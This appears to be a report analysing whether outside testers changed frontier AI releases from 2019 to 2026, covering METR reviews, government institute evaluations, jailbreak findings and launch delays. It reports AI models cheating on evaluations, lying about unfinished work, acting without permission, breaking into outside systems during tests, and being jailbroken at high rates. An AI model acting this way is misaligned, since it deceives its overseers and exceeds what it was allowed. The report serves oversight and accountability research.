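METR examined the survey again in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which concerned the danger of AI automating scientific research, including AI research. This time it found that one of the five employees had never directly given the negative answer that Anthropic attributed to all 16. METR expected Anthropic to correct the count and to add that the survey question had assumed only "modest" improvements to the tools around the model.

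These corrections would make the account of the survey accurate, but they would not make the survey much stronger evidence. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "<50% chance", so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. Even 16 sincere answers therefore could not show that the risk was very low. METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it.

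METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but called the evidence in the report inadequate. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It agreed partly because of its own tests and the absence of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field of research since its release.

All three reviews began after the models they covered were in use, so they could not have changed those releases. METR relied on public experience, so it might have reached a less reassuring verdict before launch.

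Anthropic could also veto publication of the 2026 reviews but did not, although METR reworded one minor issue in the sabotage review to reveal less about training. METR wants the company's control over future reviews limited to redactions. At publication, Anthropic had not yet publicly updated the Opus 4.6 report, though METR said it expected an update.

Outside review has not become routine. Anthropic's main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a section on external review of risk reports. But the blogger Zvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the trust that helps govern Anthropic had not requested a review of the company's August 2026 report, though it could have.

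In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) as "low" because of increased uncertainty. It had rated the risk "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). METR had argued for more uncertainty, so its criticism may have contributed to the change, but the August report also covered newer and more capable models.

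### Google's late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Public pressure can also affect what a developer discloses. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that this appeared to break a 2023 promise to the White House to publish safety reports for major new models. Google published its first card later that month. On 28 April, according to TIME, it added a 17-page document that included test results and mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.

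In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking commitments it made at an international AI summit in 2024 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). PauseAI, the campaign group that published the letter, complained mainly that the safety information had come too late and that Google had not disclosed whether governments took part in the testing, even when reporters asked.

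Google then told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI and with outside experts, including Apollo Research and the security company Dreadnode. But Google acknowledged that UK AISI had received the model only after release, so the institute's findings could not have affected the version the public first used.

The pressure probably led Google to answer in August, since the company had earlier left a media request on the same question unanswered. It is less clear whether the pressure led to the April card, which Google may already have planned. Neither disclosure is evidence that testers changed the model. Google gave the names of the outside testers to a magazine, while its technical reports from April to June had named none, by PauseAI's count.

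### How to compare two versions

The first step in tracking changes to a system card is to save dated copies, because a developer can replace the card at the same web address. The second is to compare the full texts by computer, because the company's own list of changes may be incomplete. The last is to ask what someone relying on the old version would have got wrong.

Anthropic lists dated changes at the front of the Opus 4.6 system card, which it revised at least three times in February 2026. Many of the changes were trivial, such as correcting a benchmark score from 70.7% to 70.6%. On 10 February, however, Anthropic changed a commitment covering "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5 to one covering "all future frontier models", which appears to narrow it. Anthropic says it was restoring the wording of the Opus 4.5 card, so a reader would have to check that card before concluding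 that the company had weakened its commitment.

Anthropic made a more substantial correction to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Three days after publishing it, the company clarified that red-teamers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. Readers of the first version could have thought the safeguard was better tested than it was. Anthropic does not credit an outsider in its note, so the correction is not evidence that outside review changed the report.

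OpenAI's cards can be harder to date. Readers can tell that the GPT-4 card's passage on Shane Jones was added later only from the mention of DALL·E 3. Dated notes would be especially useful for problems that were not fully fixed at launch, such as the jailbreak OpenAI was still patching when it launched GPT-5, because readers could see how long users had the vulnerable system. OpenAI published two cards for GPT-5.6, which readers can compare directly.

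A revision to a system card is a concession if it withdraws a claim, reports a worse result, narrows what the evidence covers or changes a decision. Extra caveats may do none of these, so a longer card isn't necessarily more candid. Zvi complains that in the August 2026 risk report Anthropic several times accepts a version of one of his objections but leaves its conclusion unchanged. That can be legitimate if the objection is small, but the company should explain why the objection doesn't change the conclusion.

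## Which launches went ahead with outside findings and no visible change?

Developers have sometimes launched a model without reporting any change after outsiders found a dangerous ability or a weak safeguard in it. This happened after Apollo's scheming results for o1, METR's cheating results for o3, and several findings about hacking, biology and jailbreaks. The developer may have ignored the finding, had nothing to fix, or fixed the problem without saying so.

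### The joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In late 2024, UK AISI and CAISI, then called US AISI, published full reports on two models they had tested before release. Anthropic released its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October, and the institutes published their report on 19 November. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the report followed on 18 December. Both companies received the findings before launch.

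US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers the same areas except safeguards. The institutes compared the upgraded Sonnet with its earlier version and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. They compared o1 with all four of these models.

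| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: apprentice-level hacking tasks | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

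Many of these gaps could be noise. The technical report on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) includes only 13 apprentice-level hacking tasks, so solving one more adds almost 8 percentage points. The upgraded Sonnet scored 36% at this level in the November report and 46% in the December one. The technical report on o1 also gives two scores for o1, 46% in its opening summary and 36% in the detailed results. The clearest gain was in the US hacking test, where o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them solved.

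In biology, the upgraded Sonnet performed about as well as the comparison models and well below human experts on most types of question. It beat both groups on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it could use specialist software. Raconteur's description of Sonnet as far ahead of other models in biological research fits only that result. o1 performed about as well as the best comparison models. UK AISI did not publish its own biology results for either model.

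None of these capability scores was an obvious reason to change either release, but the institutes set no danger threshold and wrote that readers should not take the results as a sign that either model was safe or appropriate to release. The o1 results are also less reassuring than they look, because the tested version had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. The institutes worked around these faults but warned that a version better at using tools might score higher.

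OpenAI mentioned the institutes' tests in the o1 system card on launch day but noted that they were "not included in this report".

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet's weak safeguards

The safeguard results for Sonnet were much worse. UK AISI tested the upgraded model with a jailbreak it had built for the earlier version using a publicly known technique, and did not adapt it. According to the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the model complied with 78% of the harmful requests in a public test set on the first attempt, and with 98% within five attempts. Its score on a hard science test barely changed under the attack, so the jailbreak did not make the model much less capable.

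Another simple attack, on the model working as an agent, raised its compliance with harmful tasks from 13% to 84%. US AISI separately tried four attacks and graded the answers for helpfulness on a five-point scale. Without an attack, 98% of answers got the lowest score, but with each of the four attacks, at least half scored 4 or 5.

The upgraded model did somewhat better than the earlier Sonnet, which had complied with almost 99% of the requests on the first attempt. UK AISI cautioned that the improvement might only be because it had tuned the attack to the earlier model. It also tried two other public attacks, one of which worked better on the upgraded model than on the earlier one.

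The institutes described the results as consistent with earlier research on other AI systems. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, was more alarmed, arguing in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* that the tests had revealed significant shortcomings in both biology and safeguards. The two readings are compatible, since a common weakness can still be serious.

Anthropic launched the model, and no known change to it is credited to the outside testing. The company introduced its classifiers against biological weapons seven months later, with Claude Opus 4. The institutes list the tested model under the released version's name but warn that an updated version might give different results. Anthropic may therefore have made a late, unreported fix, though the institutes mention none.

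### Dangerous abilities in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

SecureBio tested two snapshots of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, two weeks before OpenAI published the system card. The later snapshot beat every human expert score on SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge. It was also better than OpenAI's previous leading model at withholding practical help with dangerous work, but SecureBio did not systematically check whether jailbreaks could get around this. SecureBio concluded that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration". OpenAI reproduces that conclusion in the card but does not specifically reply to it.

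OpenAI's safeguards had covered this danger, including help to experts, since ChatGPT Agent. SecureBio's finding was a reason to check that those safeguards were strong enough, but not necessarily to add new ones.

Irregular's results for hacking were similar. It found that GPT-5.5 might remove some of the bottlenecks to large cyber operations by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. This finding matches part of OpenAI's definition of "High" cyber capability almost word for word. OpenAI had used that rating since GPT-5.3 Codex, so Irregular was in effect confirming a decision OpenAI had already made.

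A model reaches OpenAI's next rating, "Critical", by finding and exploiting serious flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or by carrying out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. The rating stayed at High from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6, while the models' results on UK AISI's tests rose sharply. One of these tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take an expert 20 hours.

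| Model | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 in its own card, 2 in later accounts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 |

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the higher figure for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI also used in the GPT-5.6 card. If GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally good at this task, a gap as large as 2 against 7 would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The rise is probably real, but ten attempts are too few to measure it well.

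In April, UK AISI thought its results might indicate that GPT-5.5 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own. By July, it judged GPT-5.6 Sol capable of this, provided the model was already inside the network and had instructions to attack.

The simulated network had no active defences, so even ten successes out of ten could not have shown that a model was Critical. Irregular ran a more relevant test on current commercial software and hardware, in which GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges and none of the nine hardest. The model found previously unknown flaws in widely used products, including one in a database system and one in a mobile operating system. OpenAI does not say in the GPT-5.6 card whether anyone reported the flaws to the products' makers.

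Some other findings were less in need of a response or harder to act on. CAISI found no broad increase in GPT-5.5's dangerous biological abilities compared with a helpful-only version of GPT-5, and only a marginal gain in hacking ability over GPT-5.3 Codex. SecureBio thought GPT-5.6 could substantially help some people, including laboratory scientists with little computing experience. OpenAI again published the finding without responding to it specifically.

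METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating so often that METR did not consider its estimate of the model's abilities robust. It relied on other tests and on incident reports from OpenAI to judge that the model would not fully automate AI research. OpenAI suggested that the cheating might come from training the model to be persistent, but described no retraining to correct the problem.

OpenAI made its cyber safeguards much stricter for GPT-5.6 Sol and reported that they blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before. It described the change as a precaution while it strengthened the system against attackers who adapt. The outside capability results may have contributed to the decision, but OpenAI does not credit them.

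### Jailbreaks in every system tested

The AI Security Institute studied more than 30 frontier systems for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards it tested. Once jailbroken, the systems gave answers to forbidden questions that were about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The time UK AISI needed to find a jailbreak rose from ten minutes to seven hours, but that comparison covers only two systems, both tested for help with biological misuse. The first jailbreak used a publicly known weakness, and the second required a new attack. A novice would probably need far longer. Two systems can't establish an industry-wide trend, and some other recent systems were still vulnerable to basic jailbreaks that anyone could find.

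UK AISI also found almost no relationship between a model's general capability and its resistance to attacks. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), which fits UK AISI's view that developers' investment in safeguards matters most.

UK AISI does not name the systems, so readers can't tell which launches went ahead with which jailbreaks. Before the institute published its results for GPT-5.5, Raconteur counted detailed evaluations of only two named models, Sonnet and o1. For nearly all the other systems, the public could not compare a finding with the developer's response.

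UK AISI tested GPT-5.6's safeguards over several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack in every round, often within hours. Some let the model work through long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. The testers could see OpenAI's exact policy and the reasoning of its monitoring system, so an ordinary attacker would probably need more time.

OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak that UK AISI reported, so these findings led to changes. But UK AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks, and OpenAI went ahead with the launch while promising more tests.

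The next improvement came with a later model, Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover only the models' own refusals, not the monitoring around them. They suggest that GPT-5.6 had considerable room for improvement at launch, but they don't show how much the outside testers contributed to the gain.

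### Unnamed testers and missing results

Some system cards mention outside testing in too little detail for readers to follow up. Four private organisations attacked GPT-5.6's safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June 2026. OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch, but doesn't name the organisations or say how many findings there were.

Google eventually named some of its outside testers for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the names don't show what the testers found, so the public can't tell whether Google had anything to fix.

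A company may publish test results but leave out details that readers need to interpret them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checks three developers' reports against STREAM, a framework for reporting chemical and biological tests. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met, at least in part, no more than 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any single test. Anthropic's report on Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23. OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

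Outside findings are hard to connect to any particular xAI or Meta launch. CAISI had no agreement with xAI until May 2026 and had announced none with Meta by then. UK AISI's anonymous totals may include models from both companies.

OpenAI appears in most of these cases partly because it published its testers' conclusions. A company that publishes nothing is harder to criticise, even if it responds to fewer findings.

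### Four explanations for the lack of visible change

The cases fall into four groups, and each requires different evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Closest case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The finding fell below the developer's threshold | A threshold published before the test, and a test hard enough to show that a model had crossed it | Irregular's results for GPT-5.6 on real software, measured against Critical |
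| Safeguards were already planned | A rating or commitment that predates the test | SecureBio's and Irregular's results for GPT-5.5 |
| The developer made a change but did not report it at the time | A later account of the repair, or a retest in which the old attack fails | CAISI's takeover of ChatGPT Agent |
| The developer set the finding aside | Proof that it knew of the flaw before launch and released the model with the flaw still present | The jailbreaks of Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

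A threshold is weak evidence if the company can move it after seeing the results. Between April and July 2026, OpenAI changed the warning levels for two of its biology tests. It made the test for picking out proteins that bind to a target stricter, lowering the level from 50% to 30%. It made the test for designing DNA sequences more lenient, raising the level from an 80% win rate over existing software to 90%. It based both new levels partly on a survey of 20 independent experts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 8% and 14%, so neither change affected the outcome, but a similar change could affect it for a model that scores closer to the threshold.

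Unreported changes are the hardest to rule out. The public learned of the July 2025 repair to ChatGPT Agent only from OpenAI's September post. Anyone who looked in August would have found no response and might have concluded that OpenAI had ignored the finding. Developers may also have made changes in other cases where neither they nor the outside testers have published an account.

The Sonnet jailbreaks are the best candidate for a finding that a developer did not act on. Anthropic had the results before launch, one of the attacks used a publicly known technique, and the institutes do not mention a fix. Testing the released model with the same attacks would largely settle whether the flaw remained.

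Sonnet still scored below human experts on most of the biology tests, so a jailbreak would have exposed less than it would in a 2026 model. That would have been a reasonable argument for launching despite the finding, but the institutes' reports do not include Anthropic's reasons.

### Should an expected result change anything?

Developers can reply that a clean result gives them nothing to fix, and that they have already planned for a result they expected. OpenAI makes a related argument in the GPT-5.6 card, writing that some universal jailbreaks will probably exist for any model and that it aims to make attackers spend considerable time and effort finding them.

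The reply works well for clean results such as CAISI's biology findings on GPT-5.5, but less well for o1, because the tested version had trouble using tools, which may have hidden some of its ability.

It is also fairly convincing for SecureBio's and Irregular's findings on GPT-5.5, because OpenAI had rated its models High before those tests began. But the High rating is broad enough to cover a large increase in danger. A model that never completes UK AISI's simulated attack and one that completes it seven times out of ten can both be rated High, yet the second needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI may have expected a High rating without expecting so large an increase.

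The reply is much weaker for jailbreaks. UK AISI has broken every system it has tested, so if developers didn't need to respond to expected jailbreaks, they would never need to fix one. The difference between ten minutes and seven hours shows that developers can do a lot about the problem.

OpenAI's own aim is a better standard, because outsiders can measure how long an attack takes. By that standard, the GPT-5.6 result is ambiguous, because UK AISI often needed only hours but had information that real attackers would lack. OpenAI could resolve this by stating in advance how many hours of expert work its safeguards should withstand, then having UK AISI attack the final version with only a customer's access.

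## Which launches did developers delay or withhold, and was outside testing the reason?

Since 2019, developers have delayed, restricted or withheld several models, citing safety, but no developer in the cases below clearly attributes its decision to an outside finding. A delay that followed from a tester's report would be strong evidence that outside testing mattered, because holding back a model can cost a company sales and let competitors catch up. The table covers only developers' own decisions, so it excludes the models that the US government held back in 2026.

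| Model or feature | Expected date | What happened | Developer's reason | Did the developer cite an outside finding? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, largest version | None given in February 2019 | Release on 5 November 2019 | Fake news, spam and impersonation | No |
| Gemini Ultra | Early 2024 | Release on 8 February 2024 | Unfinished safety checks and training | It cited outside red-teaming but no finding |
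| Voice Engine | None given in March 2024 | Access for a few partners | Impersonation | No |
| ChatGPT's voice mode | Late June 2024 | Limited trial from 30 July 2024 | Refusals, user experience and capacity | No |
| gpt-oss | June 2025, then mid-July | Release on 5 August 2025 | A research advance, then more safety tests | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | None | Access for selected partners from April 2026 | Hacking ability | No |
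| GPT-6 Astra | None | Release on 3 September 2026, with limits | Hacking ability | It cited "expert assessments", possibly its own |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | October 2026 | OpenAI withheld it | Deception and unauthorised actions | No, it cited its own researchers |
| New Anthropic models | None | Pause in general release, announced on 30 November 2026 | Weak misuse classifiers | No |

### Delays before 2026

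OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early text generator, because of its own worries, and outside research later helped end the delay. The company released four versions over nine months, from smallest to largest, while it watched for misuse and let researchers at four universities and institutes study the model. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions. The largest scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72. OpenAI wrote at the final release that this small difference had made it more inclined to release the largest version.

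Google came closer to giving outside testing as a reason to wait. When it announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it said it was still refining the model and completing safety checks, including red-teaming by trusted outside parties. But it cited no finding, and it released the model in the period it had promised, so the wait was planned.

OpenAI's Voice Engine could copy a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI limited it to a small group of partners because of the risk of impersonation, and still had not released it widely a year later.

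OpenAI postponed ChatGPT's voice mode by a month on 25 June 2024, as the last phase of GPT-4o's red-teaming was ending. It said it was improving the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content, improving the user experience and preparing its systems to serve millions of people. OpenAI may have spent some of that month working on the voice-imitation fault that red-teamers had found, but it did not link the delay to the fault, and the need for more computing capacity could have caused the delay on its own.

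OpenAI postponed gpt-oss twice but cited safety only for the second delay. In June 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the research team had done something unexpected that was worth waiting for. On 11 July he said the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, because it could not take the model back once people had downloaded it.

The second postponement lasted about three weeks, long enough for OpenAI to carry out the recommendations of METR and the other outside reviewers. The review might have contributed to the delay, or OpenAI might have waited for its own reasons and used the time to act on the recommendations. Altman did not mention the reviewers in his announcement.

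### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic's staff had already used the model to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company wrote in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model from the public, so the restriction was a judgment about this particular model.

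UK AISI published its own results about a week later. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The model also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks.

These results supported Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually good at hacking, and they came from a tester with no product to sell. But Anthropic announced the restriction before the institute published them. Anthropic may have seen some results privately earlier, though it based its public case on flaws its own staff had found.

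The restriction also affected later models. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter reports in *Behold Mythos!* that Anthropic split the next version in two. Selected partners got the model's full abilities, while the public version refuses risky requests or passes them to a weaker model. An Anthropic product manager told Axios, in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. Anthropic could therefore sell a model of this kind widely about two months after the first announcement.

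### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because of the model's hacking ability. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, the company wrote that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for that ability, the level above High. Altman said the company needed "a little longer" to release Astra safely, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026).

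OpenAI based its conclusion on in-house evaluations from the previous few days, "in addition to expert assessments". The wording doesn't make clear whether the experts worked for OpenAI. If they were outsiders, this case comes closest of all of these to a delay that outside testing helped cause. But The Straits Times also reported that when OpenAI announced the slowdown, it was still planning to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test Astra's abilities. Those tests could have affected how OpenAI eventually released the model, but not its decision on 7 August.

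OpenAI was worried about what customers might do with Astra, but also about whether its own staff could contain the model, which gave it another reason to slow down. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios reported that members of OpenAI's technical staff said at a security conference, in the week of the announcement, that the company was slowing its testing while it improved its security. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet new rules, and began using isolated test environments and more monitoring.

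By 1 September, OpenAI had gathered more evidence and decided that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, its first model to do so. The company limited Astra's most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of testers, as Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*. It released the model two days later, according to Franzen (2026) in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*.

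OpenAI had never announced a launch date for Astra, so outsiders can't tell exactly how long the delay was, but it was less than four weeks unless the company had meant to launch before 7 August. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers alignment tests by UK AISI and Apollo Research. These tests may have helped OpenAI decide it could launch, but the company had slowed the release because of the model's hacking ability, which is separate from alignment.

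### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, less than four weeks after that launch, OpenAI said it would not release the next version as planned. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the company had aimed to release it in October and that its own researchers had raised the safety concerns during internal testing.

GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. But OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. Jain also said it was more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI seems to have cancelled the release, since Zeff reported that the company would work on the safety of future models instead, although *OpenAI delays latest model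 over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called the decision a delay.

This is the clearest case in which poor safety results stopped a release, and OpenAI credits its own staff with finding the problems. Earlier, in April, Apollo found that GPT-5.5 lied about unfinished work far more often than its predecessor, but OpenAI published that result and launched the model.

The two decisions are not enough to show that OpenAI acts only on what its own staff find. Press accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra give no deception rate to compare with Apollo's, and the model's tendency to act without permission may have mattered more. OpenAI's agents had also broken into another company's systems between the two decisions, so the same fault probably seemed more dangerous in September. Even so, Apollo warned before GPT-5.5's release of a kind of dishonesty in the model that OpenAI later gave as a reason to withhold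 another model.

### Anthropic's three delays in November 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, disclosed three separate delays on 30 November:

- **Training.** Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, which a thief could use to run the model.
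- **Public release.** It paused the general release of new frontier models, pushing back some launches, until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse.
- **Internal use.** It limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

Press accounts sometimes confused Anthropic's training pause with its release pause. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described the six weeks as a delay to a model's release. But *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei applies the six weeks only to training. He said Anthropic would extend that delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported the release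 pause, for which Amodei gave no end date.

Amodei names no outside tester in announcing any of the three. He says that Anthropic delayed the training proactively and that no security or safety incident prompted it. On the classifiers, he writes that "we found they were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The most natural reading is that Anthropic's own staff made that judgment. Outsiders could have contributed to it, though this is a guess. UK AISI and CAISI had found weaknesses in earlier Anthropic classifiers, and by November the company had embedded evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

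Anthropic's release pause is unusual because weak safeguards caused it. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 despite jailbreaks that UK AISI had found or still expected to find. If Anthropic did hold finished models back until its classifiers improved, it applied a stricter rule than OpenAI had in those cases. It is hard to judge how much stricter, because in the passage on the pause Amodei did not name the delayed models or give a test score that the classifiers had to reach.

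### Google, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

The best-documented delays over safety come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta did withhold Voicebox, a speech generator, in 2023 because of possible misuse, much as OpenAI did with Voice Engine. But Meta postponed Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, in 2025, reportedly because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. A new reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was also late, which press reports attributed to disappointing performance and trouble with Chinese-made chips.

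It is unclear whether xAI or any Chinese developer has held back a frontier model over safety. A company that doesn't announce launch dates can postpone a model without outsiders noticing, and may have little reason to explain the delay afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic are also unusually willing to publicise their caution, so their prominence in this section doesn't prove they delay models more often than other developers.

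In August 2026, Meta disclosed that one of its models had got into another organisation's computer system, which gave it a reason to reconsider the release. Meta had already released the model by then, according to The Straits Times.

### Explanations other than safety

A company can have several reasons for a delay and announce the most flattering one. Four other explanations are plausible in at least some of these cases.

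Product readiness is the hardest reason to separate from safety. An AI agent that lies about its work or exceeds its instructions is both dangerous and a bad product. OpenAI could have withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it expected customers to complain. The same tests would support both reasons, so even a full set of results wouldn't show which one mattered more to the company.

Computing capacity may help to explain why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. The model cost customers about twice as much as the versions that replaced it in June, which suggests it was expensive to run. A shortage of capacity would be a good reason to start with few customers and expand once a cheaper version was ready. But it would not explain why Anthropic blocked the public version from answering questions about security, biology and chemistry, since the classifiers that do this use some computing power and make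 the product less useful. Anthropic's actions in June therefore fit the safety explanation better, though both explanations could be true.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic's training delay would have happened anyway, because the company had finished the initial training of one group of models and was moving its computers to the next stage of their development. Other commenters replied that Anthropic was also moving researchers to safety work, and that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. These are reasonable arguments about incentives, but records of how Anthropic used its computers in November and December would be much better evidence.

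The usual suspicion about Mythos Preview is that Anthropic wanted publicity. *Behold Mythos!* reports that some observers saw the company's warnings as an attempt to persuade the market that it had the most powerful technology, but considers the split between a restricted and a public version reasonable. UK AISI's results make the suspicion less convincing because they show that the model was better at hacking than its predecessors, though they don't rule out publicity as an additional motive.

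In November, Amodei openly presented Anthropic's delays as first steps towards rules he wants governments to impose on every developer. Anthropic had joined the stock market on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). A newly listed share can move for many reasons in a day, so this doesn't show that the delay was good for business, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a serious loss.

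OpenAI's announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra also came at a convenient time, one day before AI executives met President Trump in Washington. But it was mixed publicity, because the company had to admit that its newest model was less honest than the previous one.

Competition usually discourages delays, but its effect depends on what rivals are doing. On the day OpenAI postponed gpt-oss for the second time, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model, and some people speculated that OpenAI wanted time to match it. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, it had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it already had a new flagship on sale and had relatively little to lose by skipping a version.

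Amodei argues that a six-week delay is a substantial sacrifice because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The sacrifice is smaller if competitors also slow down, and OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models in September. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) doubts that the delay will do much for safety. Using a model, his group estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. He thinks that is a slight underestimate.

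Lifland expects more from another Anthropic measure, an experimental 14-day wait before the company uses a new model for research on improving later ones. His group estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up while AI increasingly automated its own development. He and Amodei disagree partly about what to measure, since a six-week delay could matter a great deal in a race for customers and still make little difference to when AI becomes dangerous.

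In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite a near-term disadvantage and sometimes does not, and that circumstances sometimes force its decision in ways that outsiders can't easily see.

### Indirect effects of outside testing

Outside testing can slow a company down even without producing a finding about a particular launch. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had taken unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. One involved an outside organisation's test environment that had internet access by mistake. UK AISI separately reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

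*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused some of the riskier training of unreleased models for several weeks, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and stopped developing some new features. These measures may well have delayed later launches, although Anthropic named none. The company also paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models.

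METR may have had a different kind of influence. In early November, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. A few weeks later, Amodei announced the 14-day wait, which is meant to slow this process. Ortutay notes the close timing but does not report that the estimate led to the wait. Amodei had already called for a slowdown in September, so METR's estimate may only have strengthened his view.

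OpenAI and Anthropic did not credit any outside tester for these delays, which is fairly good evidence that outside findings were not the main reason for most of them. Both companies had publicly credited UK AISI and CAISI with finding flaws in their safeguards in 2025. Naming a tester would also have helped a company whose critics suspected it of seeking publicity, because the tester could have confirmed that the problem was real. Still, a company might keep quiet about a finding that caused a delay because it had promised the tester confidentiality or wanted the credit for being cautious.

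## What changed when the US government held models back in 2026?

The US government intervened in two launches in June 2026. It forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after their release. Two weeks later, it asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 to only a small group of companies at first. Fable 5 returned after 19 days, and GPT-5.6 became generally available after 13 days. By then Anthropic had added a new safeguard to Fable 5, and OpenAI had published a second, fuller system card for GPT-5.6.

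Outside researchers found the flaw that triggered the order against Anthropic. However, they found it after the launch, and officials learned of it through a phone call, not through a testing agreement.
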